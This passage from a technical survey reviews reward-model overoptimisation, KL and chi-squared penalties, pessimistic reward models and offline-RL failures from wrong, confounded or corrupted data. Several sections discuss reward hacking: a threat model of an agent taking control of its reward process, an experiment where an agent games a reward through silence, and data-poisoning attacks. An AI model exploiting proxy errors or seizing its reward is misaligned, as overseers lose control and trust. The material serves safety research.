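The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The second returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

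Gold scores improved with larger proxy reward models and more comparisons, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the reference policy.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence from its starting point, but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as that of stopping training early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

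Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data do not clearly favour either formula. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation.

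### How much optimisation the comparisons support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. They prove that a policy based on M comparisons, with a divergence of at most K nats from the reference, cannot raise the average reward by more than

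σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

The second limit has the same source as the optimiser's curse. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant responses among those 2M. If p is 1%, 3,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 4.1 nats and a gain of at most 2.9σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the figures are 8.7 nats and 4.2σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by less than half. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound.

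They then tested the formula with newer models than Gao and colleagues had: a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it held up across model sizes, noisy labels and two optimisation methods. This fit is better than one might expect, since the theory treats every response as unrelated to the others, while a neural network generalises between similar responses. The theoretical ceiling levels off but never falls, so it does not explain why the gold score declines.

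### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Simple noise does not explain the decline either. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variances, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average. Gao and colleagues point out that the true reward would then fall short of the proxy but never go down. The proxy must have some other flaw, such as very large errors or errors that depend on the quality of the response.

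A KL penalty can be a poor defence against very large errors. Say the reference policy produces some output once in a million responses, and the reward model wrongly gives that output a score of 10,000. Raising its probability to 1% costs

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999),

or about 0.08 nats, and adds 100 to the mean proxy reward. If the output were ten times rarer to begin with, the cost would rise by only 0.02 nats.

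*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formalizes this weakness by proving that, when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another policy can have arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose this chance is 1/t² under the reference policy, and a new policy raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t to 100/t. Mean reward then rises by about 100 or more, while the KL divergence is 0.13 nats if t is 10,000 and 0.0017 nats if t is a million. If the chance instead fell as e⁻ᵗ, the same change would produce a divergence of about 100 nats however large t was.

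When the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference must have nearly the same true reward as the reference. The reward model can therefore give the policy a very high score even though its responses are no better on average than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. They show a similar failure for an optimiser that picks outputs above a high score threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence.

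The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalised run would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. Scores on 16,000 texts by a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing like the output in the example. The best sequence it found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy and raise mean reward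 by less than 0.03. A search can cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores do not guarantee light-tailed errors, but heavy tails seem an unlikely cause of the decline in these models.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. Errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. For example, if scores are exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for ordinary ones, the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary responses, and no penalty on divergence from the reference policy fixes this.

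A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it has a drawback in some applications. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with a capped reward would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap.

### A penalty on the ratio itself

The one-in-a-million change has a chi-squared divergence of about 100, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. The chi-squared divergence averages (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, so it grows in proportion to the probability ratio, whereas the KL divergence grows with the ratio's logarithm.

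It also measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. The mean error on the new policy's responses is at most

root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses × √(1 + chi-squared divergence).

In the example, an error of 10,000 on one response in a million gives a root-mean-square error of 10 under the reference policy. The bound on the new policy's mean error is 10 × √101, or about 100.5, and the actual mean error is 100. KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the bound above for differences between scores and builds a training method on it.

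χPO changes one line of DPO. It replaces ln z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref, with z + ln z, and clips the resulting reward differences to a fixed range. At β = 0.1 and before clipping, multiplying one response's probability by 10,000 while leaving another's unchanged implies a reward difference of 0.92 under DPO and about 1,000 under χPO. χPO would therefore make such a change only if the comparisons supported a vast difference in quality. χPO keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can cut a probability to exactly zero, and the rearrangement behind DPO then no longer works.

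χPO has a single-policy guarantee, so the data need to cover only one good policy, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model can represent. The bound for χPO still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and the best β depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee if people's preferences may take any form, for instance preferring a to b, b to c and c to a.

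One of their examples shows how DPO and χPO differ with the same data. The reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers have a probability of 0.5% each, one worth 1 and the other 0. All others are worth 0. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the fitted rewards may then swap their values. In that case, at β = 0.1, DPO gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time and the decent answer 40%, for an average of 0.20. χPO gives them 3% and 93% of the time, for an average of 0.47. A larger β makes DPO less likely to give the worthless rare answer but also keeps it closer to the reference policy, which gives worthless answers about half the time, so DPO's average never exceeds about 0.42.

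### Why a supervised loss is not enough

A simpler remedy adds to DPO a supervised loss that penalizes the policy for giving baseline responses low probability. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives this loss from a pessimistic objective. The objective evaluates each policy under the reward function that makes it look worst relative to a baseline, with a penalty on reward functions that fit the comparisons badly. The method then looks for the policy that does best under this evaluation.

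Reducing this contest to a simple loss involves swapping the order in which the policy and the opponent move. The swap requires a convexity condition, roughly that any blend of two allowed choices is also allowed. Huang and colleagues argue that language models do not meet this condition, because no single network of the same design can generally output the average of two networks' probabilities. They prove that without convexity, the combined loss has no single-policy guarantee.

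In the four-answer example, the problem is that the model can represent only two policies, one for each way of ranking the rare answers. The comparisons do not distinguish between them, and the supervised loss is the same for both because the reference policy gives the two rare answers equal probability. A mixture of the two policies would hedge against the error, but the model cannot represent it.

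### Choosing among sampled answers

Best-of-n sampling can exploit the same rare errors. An overrated answer that comes up once in 10,000 samples has a 0.2% chance of being among 16 candidates and a 63% chance of being among 10,000. On some problems, drawing more candidates makes the answers worse. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the loss on these problems is at least a constant times √n × ε, up to a fixed maximum, where ε is the reward model's typical error.

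The chi-squared penalty suggests a more cautious rule. With this penalty alone, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by

(score − threshold)/β,

or by zero if the score is below the threshold, where the threshold makes the probabilities add up to 1. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the factor cannot exceed 11. The overrated answer would therefore appear at most 0.11% of the time, however many samples the program draws. A program can apply the rule by sampling answers and accepting each with a probability proportional to its factor. The same cap limits a truly excellent answer that the reference policy rarely produces. The pessimistic selection algorithm proposed in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* follows this approach.

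### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

The methods so far leave the reward model's mistakes in place and limit how far the policy can use them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, try to remove the mistakes, much as conservative objective models do for designs. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

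1. For each prompt, sample 64 responses from a model that imitates the data, and take the one with the highest current score.
2. Lower its score relative to that of a response from the reference policy, while still fitting the recorded comparisons.

The second part of step 2 limits the pessimism, because lowering the scores of good responses makes the reward model worse at predicting some of the recorded choices. If the class of reward models includes the true reward, Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling does about as well with the new scores as with any other reward model, provided that the data cover the resulting policy.

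They tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, with language and reward models of 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. With 64 samples, best-of-n won 39.2% of these comparisons using the pessimistic scores and 32.0% using the ordinary ones. The results for PPO bear on whether a KL penalty is still necessary:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from reference |
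|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on ordinary scores collapsed but the one trained on pessimistic scores did not, so a large divergence from the reference policy is not always a sign of failure. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic scores made the results worse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to excessive pessimism. The best result beat the ordinary method by only 0.6 percentage points, so on this task PET replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it.

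The theorem does not cover the most striking result in the table, where PPO went more than 100 nats from the reference policy. PET lowers scores only for responses found by best-of-64 sampling, which stays within about 3.2 nats of the model it samples from. Farther away, the scores depend on how the reward model generalises. A stronger optimiser or a larger model might still find overrated responses there, as a new search method might with conservative objective models.

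Xu and colleagues also ran several rival methods, including χPO, which gives a rare independent test of it. On the summaries, χPO won 39.2% of comparisons with human writing, DPO 38.8%, and DPO with the supervised loss 34.0%. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, χPO scored 92.8, DPO 95.0, DPO with the supervised loss 93.5, and PET 98.3. χPO's theoretical advantage over DPO hardly shows in these figures. The test is weak, however, because Xu and colleagues had to write their own version of χPO and were promoting a competing method. They left out the pessimistic selection algorithm because they could generate only 64 samples, while its inventors used 8,192.

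### When the reference policy is only an imitation

All these penalties are based on the assumption that staying close to the reference policy is safe. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask what happens if the reference policy merely imitates people the designers trust.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Imitation training makes the divergence of the trusted people from the imitator small, and this divergence is only 0.01 nats if the imitator gives a probability of 1% to an action the people never take. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes that action.

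The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator and an agent that acts over a long lifetime. The argument has four premises:

1. The reward is an imperfect measure of what the designers want, and policies that earn nearly the maximum are dangerous. An agent might, for example, take control of the process that issues its rewards.
2. The imitator is Bayesian. It considers every computer program that could have produced the trusted people's actions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight.
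3. At some point an event occurs that has never happened before and that a short program can describe.
4. A short program can also describe a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.

For every program in the imitator's mixture, there is another that behaves identically until the new event and then pursues reward. Both make the same predictions about everything so far, so past data can't distinguish them, and the second gets less weight only because it is longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the programs that switch keep at least about a millionth of the total weight. A reward-seeking agent that follows them from the event onwards adds at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, of KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life. A KL limit that allows this much divergence therefore allows nearly maximal reward, even if the trusted people would never have behaved that way.

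More training data helps very little. Once the simplest new events have occurred in the data, the next one takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. As an analogy, they compare the simplest new thing that happened to someone in the past month with the simplest new thing that happened in their second month of life.

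Using another measure of distance instead of KL divergence would not necessarily be safer. If the limit applies to total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even when the reference policy is the trusted policy. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that whatever is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible.

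### A silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a mild version of the problem in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small language model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because it either had no effect on the agent or kept it from learning anything. The researchers instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

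The agent learned to say nothing as the teacher, which led the student to say nothing too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish this pattern, and Mixtral then continued it with almost no further use of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also learned to leave less blank space between turns, which fitted more rewards into the conversation.

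GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unoptimised teacher 85% of the time over the agent with a divergence budget of 10 nats, and 89% of the time over the agent with a budget of 20 nats. When conversations were longer but the total divergence budget stayed the same, empty turns were at least as frequent, despite the lower divergence per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

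A budget of 10 nats lets the agent do consistently what the reference policy does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator to a simple behaviour with only a small KL divergence. It does not test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, no unprecedented event triggered the change, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning high reward. The sample was small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. The theorem concerns an ideal form of prediction that no computer can carry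 out, so it is more a warning about what might happen when imitation is more careful and considers more possibilities than a forecast for any particular system.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy applies pessimism to the reference policy. The imitator keeps every hypothesis about the trusted people that remains plausible enough, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. Suppose three hypotheses remain, and they give actions A, B and C these probabilities:

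| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Third hypothesis | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0 |

The imitator's action probabilities add up to 0.79, and with the remaining probability of 0.21 it asks a person for help instead of acting. It never chooses C, because two hypotheses assign C zero probability. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would give C a small probability, which an optimiser could amplify.

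If the true description of the trusted people is among the hypotheses kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than those people would. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues can include the true description with any desired probability by keeping enough hypotheses, but keeping more means asking for help more often.

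The requests become rarer over time, but not necessarily quickly. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum, so the probability of a request must approach zero. A probability that falls as 1/√t would meet this condition and still lead to about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps. An agent barred from doing anything people might not do also gives up some of the performance that a more capable system could reach.

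Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large language model, so there are no experiments with it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a first step, with its members representing the plausible hypotheses. They hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover every hypothesis that matters. If every member assigns some probability to an action that people would never take, the minimum across members is also above zero.

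## Failures that come from the data

Cohen and colleagues were concerned that an imitator may not match the people it copies. Staying close to the data can also fail if the records contain wrong rewards or outcomes, omit a factor that influenced them, or lack situations that the policy will encounter.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in which staying near the data worked better than intended. The researchers replaced the rewards in benchmark datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed, and then trained five offline algorithms. These included CQL, IQL, a practical version of Xie and colleagues' method, and adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC), which trains a policy against a deliberately unfavourable critic.

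The table gives ATAC's D4RL scores, averaged over ten seeds.

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopping robot, mixed | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walking robot, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Running robot, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
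| Running robot, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the hopping robot's medium dataset, the reversed rewards penalised the agent for staying upright and moving forward. It still did both, and scored higher than an agent trained on the true rewards.

Part of the explanation is that a pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to anything that leads out of the data, so it favours policies that can stay inside the data for a long time. The researchers call this a survival instinct. The other part is that the data have a helpful bias. An episode ends when the hopping robot falls, so the long episodes are the ones in which it hopped well.

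Suppose every reward is zero, the discount is 0.99, and the algorithm values leaving the data at −100. A path that leaves after 50 steps is worth −60.5, and one that leaves after 500 steps is worth −0.7, so the algorithm prefers the longer path without any information about the task. Reversed rewards require more pessimism. If every step earns −1, staying in the data forever is worth −100, so leaving must be worth less than that, as with MOReL's HALT state. The settings for ATAC allowed estimates as low as −200 here. At that value, leaving after 50 steps is worth about −161.

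A general version of this result has been proved for sufficiently pessimistic algorithms. If the data cover an optimal policy, such an algorithm approximately maximises the recorded reward among policies that stay in the data's support. If all the policies in the support that score well on the recorded reward are also good under the true reward, the algorithm learns a good policy even when the recorded reward is wrong.

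The running robot's results fit this account. Its episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. The medium-expert data support both good and mediocre running, and the wrong rewards cut ATAC's score by about half. The expert data support little besides good running, so the rewards hardly matter. The hopping robot's mixed data come from many different policies and allow more ways to survive, which makes the true rewards more important.

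Data from goal-seeking tasks can have a similar bias. In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg, behavioural cloning succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with the true rewards 82%, and ATAC with reversed rewards 92%. The data marked each success as a permanent end state, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. The researchers note that such data would generally lack the helpful bias without those markers.

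Two details of the experiments limit what we can conclude from them. The researchers tuned each algorithm's pessimism separately for every dataset and type of reward, using true scores that someone with only a wrong reward would not have. They also deleted the steps in which the hopping and walking robots fell, because otherwise a fallen robot would have counted as being inside the data. Deleting the falls left ATAC's scores with the true rewards about the same, but it changed CQL's. On the walking robot's medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true rewards when the falls were kept, 2.1 with the true rewards when they were deleted, and 2.0 with zero rewards, so its failure there is not evidence about wrong rewards.

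These results can be read as a form of robustness. If people stop an experiment before anything dangerous happens, the data contain information about safety that nobody has to write into a reward. The researchers tested this on 16 datasets in which simulated robots could incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They removed every step with a cost and ran ATAC on the rest. ATAC kept within the cost limit on 9 datasets, compared with 7 for the best specialised method on each dataset. But on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, its costs were about three to six times the limit.

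The results also mean that an algorithm can score well on a benchmark without learning anything from the rewards, so the researchers propose training with wrong rewards as a control. Their measure of helpful bias divides the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst score under the three wrong rewards. With a best score of 100, the measure is 11.8 for the hopping robot's medium data and 1.7 for the running robot's medium-expert data. A high score on the first dataset is therefore much weaker evidence that an algorithm uses rewards well than a high score on the second.

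A conservative method's bias toward the data can also work against the user. If clinicians have consistently undertreated one group of patients, a policy that stays close to their recorded decisions will tend to undertreat that group too, and relabelling the rewards may not change this.

### Hidden causes

Records can also be accurate and plentiful and still support the wrong decision. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are stable. Clinicians can see which is which, but the records don't say. The chance that the next hour's glucose reading is healthy depends on both the patient and the dose:

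| | Severely ill | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower dose | 30% | 80% |
| Higher dose | 50% | 90% |

Suppose a higher dose works better than a lower one for every patient, but clinicians give it to 90% of severely ill patients and only 10% of stable ones, and the dataset doesn't record severity. In the data, the higher dose succeeds 54% of the time and the lower dose 75%. With 50,000 records of each dose, Hoeffding's 95% margin is only 0.6 percentage points, so a pessimistic rule chooses the lower dose, with a lower bound of about 74% on its success rate. When every patient gets that dose, it succeeds 55% of the time. The learned policy is therefore worse than the clinicians' behaviour policy, which achieved 64.5%, and worse than giving everyone the higher dose, which would have achieved 70%.

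No safeguard from the earlier sections would catch this. Both doses are common, so a policy constraint permits either, and CQL penalises them equally. The members of an ensemble trained on so many records would agree with one another, and more records would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The usual guarantees don't apply, because they require the recorded state to include every confounder, meaning anything that affects both the choice of action and its outcome. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes pessimism as a principle for data without unrecorded confounders, although lower bounds taken state by state give some protection.

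The method in that paper assumes a limit on how strongly a hidden cause can influence the recorded choices, then plans for the worst case within that limit. In a simple version, an analyst might assume that clinicians give each dose to between 10% and 90% of every kind of patient. Each record of the lower dose then stands for at least 1/0.9, or 1.11, patients of the same kind. The lower dose's 37,500 recorded successes stand for at least 41,667 of the 100,000 patients, so the dose would succeed at least 42% of the time if everyone got it. The same reasoning about failures gives a maximum of 86%. For the higher dose, the range is 30% to 74%.

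The ranges contain the true values of 55% and 70%, and their overlap shows that the records aren't enough to tell which dose is better. But a rule that maximises the worst case would pick the lower dose, because its worst case is 42%, compared with 30% for the higher dose. To find the better dose, the hospital needs more information about how its clinicians chose doses.

An instrumental variable can make it possible to estimate an action's effect when a hidden cause influences both the action and the outcome. The variable must change the action, have no other effect on the outcome, and be unrelated to the hidden cause. Suppose the ordering software suggests the higher dose on randomly chosen days, which makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to give it to either kind of patient. The overall success rate is then 65.25% on those days and 63.75% on the others. Dividing the 1.5-point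 difference by 0.10 gives 15 points, which is exactly the benefit of giving everyone the higher dose.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) combines this idea with pessimism. With a valid instrument, and under coverage and realisability assumptions, the learned policy's shortfall is at most of order ln(NT)/√(NT), where NT is the number of recorded steps. More data therefore help, unlike in the dosing example. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) instead uses recorded variables to estimate "bridge functions" that account for the hidden cause, and applies pessimism to errors in those estimates. Both approaches need suitable variables in the records, and a user can rarely confirm from the data alone that a variable qualifies.

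### Corrupted records

Small amounts of tampering can do the same kind of damage. Suppose a million records are spread evenly over 10 states and 10 doses, so each combination has 10,000 records, and an attacker can alter 0.1% of the dataset, or 1,000 records. In one state, the attacker changes 1,000 failures to successes for a dose that works 50% of the time. Its recorded success rate rises to 60%, with a margin of 1.4 percentage points, so the pessimistic rule chooses it over a better dose that works 55% of the time.

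Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use a similar construction in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* to prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem. Even an algorithm given the fact that 0.1% of the records may be false can't distinguish a first dose that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time but whose recorded rate an attacker has raised to 60%. Whichever dose the algorithm chooses, it loses 5 points in one of the two cases. A dataset a thousand times larger would not help, because the attacker could alter a thousand times as many records.

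In linear models with d features and tasks of H steps, no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times d × H × ε, where ε is the fraction of altered records. This limit grows with d because the attacker can concentrate all the changes on the part of the problem with the least data. With 1,000 features, even 0.1% corruption can make the guarantee worthless. The result holds if the attacker alters only rewards, and even if the learner chose how to collect the data.

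Zhang and colleagues analyse a defence that replaces ordinary regression with a robust version, which limits the influence of extreme records. A single false reward of 1,000,000 among 10,000 records raises an ordinary average by 100, but a robust fit can discount it. Altered records that look ordinary, such as the 1,000 false successes, are harder to discount. When the data cover everything, the robust fit needs no pessimism penalty. When they don't, it needs a penalty that allows for corruption as well as sampling error, so the user has to know ε. Zhang and colleagues prove that no offline method can in general adapt to an unknown ε.

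*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) moves beyond linear models and also allows corruption during data collection, when one altered step can change everything that follows. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) considers an attacker who can change both the behaviour shown and people's choices in a fraction of the comparisons in a preference dataset. This is a harsher test than Coste and colleagues' randomly flipped labels, because an attacker can choose the comparisons that do the most harm.

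How much corruption hurts in practice depends on the dataset. Reversing every reward, which is about as extreme as reward corruption can be, did not harm ATAC on the hopping robot's medium data but cut its score by more than half on the running robot's medium-expert data. The states and actions in those datasets were accurate, however, and an attacker can falsify those too.

Another defence uses a small set of trusted episodes. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to tell these episodes from the rest of the dataset, then imitates the dataset with more weight on episodes that resemble the trusted ones. In the usual form of the weighting, an episode with a 90% predicted probability of being trusted gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and one at 10% gets 0.11. The method needs no knowledge of how the attacker works, but the trusted set must be representative, since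 good behaviour missing from it could also get a low weight.

### Unfamiliar states at deployment

Even when the records are correct, a policy may encounter states they don't contain. A constraint that keeps doses close to those clinicians gave in recorded states provides no guidance for a patient unlike any in the records. A policy's own actions can also lead it into such states. If each step has a 1% chance of leaving the recorded states, the policy has a 63% chance of leaving them within 100 steps.

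In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, researchers trained IQL agents offline on six D4RL tasks and then let them continue learning online. Throughout, they measured the squared difference between the agent's action and a near-optimal expert's, averaged over three sets of states: those in the training data, those in held-out data, and those the agent visited. In many of the tasks, online learning reduced the error in visited states while the other two errors stayed flat. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance.

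The researchers conclude that current methods may already learn close to the best policy they can in states like the recorded ones. An earlier study by Fu and colleagues examined the accuracy of values and policies only on the relatively easy D4RL locomotion tasks and did not identify this problem. The measure also has limits, because a small difference from the expert's action can be harmless in one state and disastrous in another.

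Broader data can help. Performance generally improved as the researchers added more noise to an expert's actions during data collection, even though the recorded actions became worse. The rewards here were correct, unlike in the wrong-reward experiments, where diverse data sometimes hurt. Broad data give a learner more ways to behave, so the learner needs good rewards to choose among them.

The same study also tried improving the policy during deployment. One method shifts each action slightly in the direction that increases the frozen Q-function. Another keeps training the policy on the states it visits, with a KL penalty for departing from the original policy. Both improved on IQL in many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin. This is nearly the opposite of pessimism, because the policy relies more on the Q-function in states with little or no data. It worked on these benchmarks, but the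 direction that increases the Q-function could be wrong for a patient unlike any in the records.

How a network behaves in new states depends on its representation, the internal features it computes from each input. If a new state produces nearly the same features as a recorded one, the network will treat the two alike, even if it shouldn't. Geng, Li and colleagues, in *Effective Offline RL Needs Going Beyond Pessimism*, report that pessimism alone is not enough for good performance, and that regularising representations accounts for much of the improvement in modern offline methods. They also found measurements of a representation that predict how well a method will perform. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) points out that good representations must do far more than allow the network to express the correct values.

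A more direct approach is to penalise unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, add a second penalty to CQL's loss:

weight × (average value of unfamiliar states − average value of recorded states).

Disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics models identifies unfamiliar states, and the penalty lowers their estimated values, most strongly where those values are high. This is meant to make the agent avoid unfamiliar states, or return to familiar ones if it leaves them. But the dataset contains no transitions into states outside it, so the Bellman update can't pass the low values back directly to earlier states, and the penalty affects the policy only through how the network generalises.

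The proof of the first main theorem, that estimates stay below the true values, needs the new penalty to be small enough relative to CQL's, while the proof of the second, that unfamiliar states get lower values, needs it to be large enough. The first proof also assumes exact knowledge of the rewards and dynamics, which no dataset provides for states it doesn't contain.

Li and colleagues trained agents on about 1,000 expert runs through a maze, all with the same start and goal, and then started them at random points. Their method did better than CQL, BEAR and behavioural cloning in both mazes, over three seeds. It also scored higher than CQL on 22 of 24 D4RL datasets, though often by less than the variation between seeds. On the hopping robot's medium data, it scored 76.4 and CQL scored 63.0. But on the running robot's expert data, it scored 71.3, while CQL scored 80.2 and behavioural cloning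 94.2. Cloning also did better on four of the eight locomotion datasets that contained expert data. Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive conservatism, and add that their measure of unfamiliarity may be imprecise when states have many dimensions.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) notes that existing offline methods lack formal guarantees of long-term safety when conditions at deployment differ greatly from those in the data. It proposes combining conservative value estimates with explicit limits on future costs.

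### Low error on the data, large loss after optimisation

A reward model, like a policy, can have low error on the data and high error where it matters. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) argues that a small training error need not bound the loss after optimisation.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 99% of the responses in a dataset are worth 0.9 and receive exactly that score. The other 1% are all the same response, which is worth 0 but receives a score of 1. The average error is only 0.01, and it would be about the same on held-out data. But an optimiser that picks the highest score always gives the worthless response, so its true reward is 0 instead of 0.9. The same can happen at any average error above zero if a bad response is rare enough in the data.

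The loss does have a limit if every possible response is common enough. In a single choice, it is at most

average error / smallest share of the data that any response has.

The optimiser picks a worse response only if the errors on that response and on the best one add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. Each error counts towards the average in proportion to the response's share of the data, so the reward lost is at most the average error divided by the smallest share. With four responses at 25% each and an average error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. In the example above, the smallest share is 1% and the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. With a million possible responses, at least one has a share of at most one in a million, so keeping the limit below 0.1 requires an average error below one in ten million. A finite dataset also leaves out most of the possible responses,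 and its training error then puts no limit on the loss.

A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough for the error. With the data's frequencies as the reference policy and β = 0.1, the best policy gives the worthless response 2.7% of the time, and the loss is 0.02. With β = 0.01, it gives that response more than 99% of the time. Nobody can tell from the average error how strong the penalty needs to be, but anyone who read a few of the optimised policy's responses under the weaker penalty would see the problem.

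## Choosing the strength of conservatism, and what happens when learning resumes

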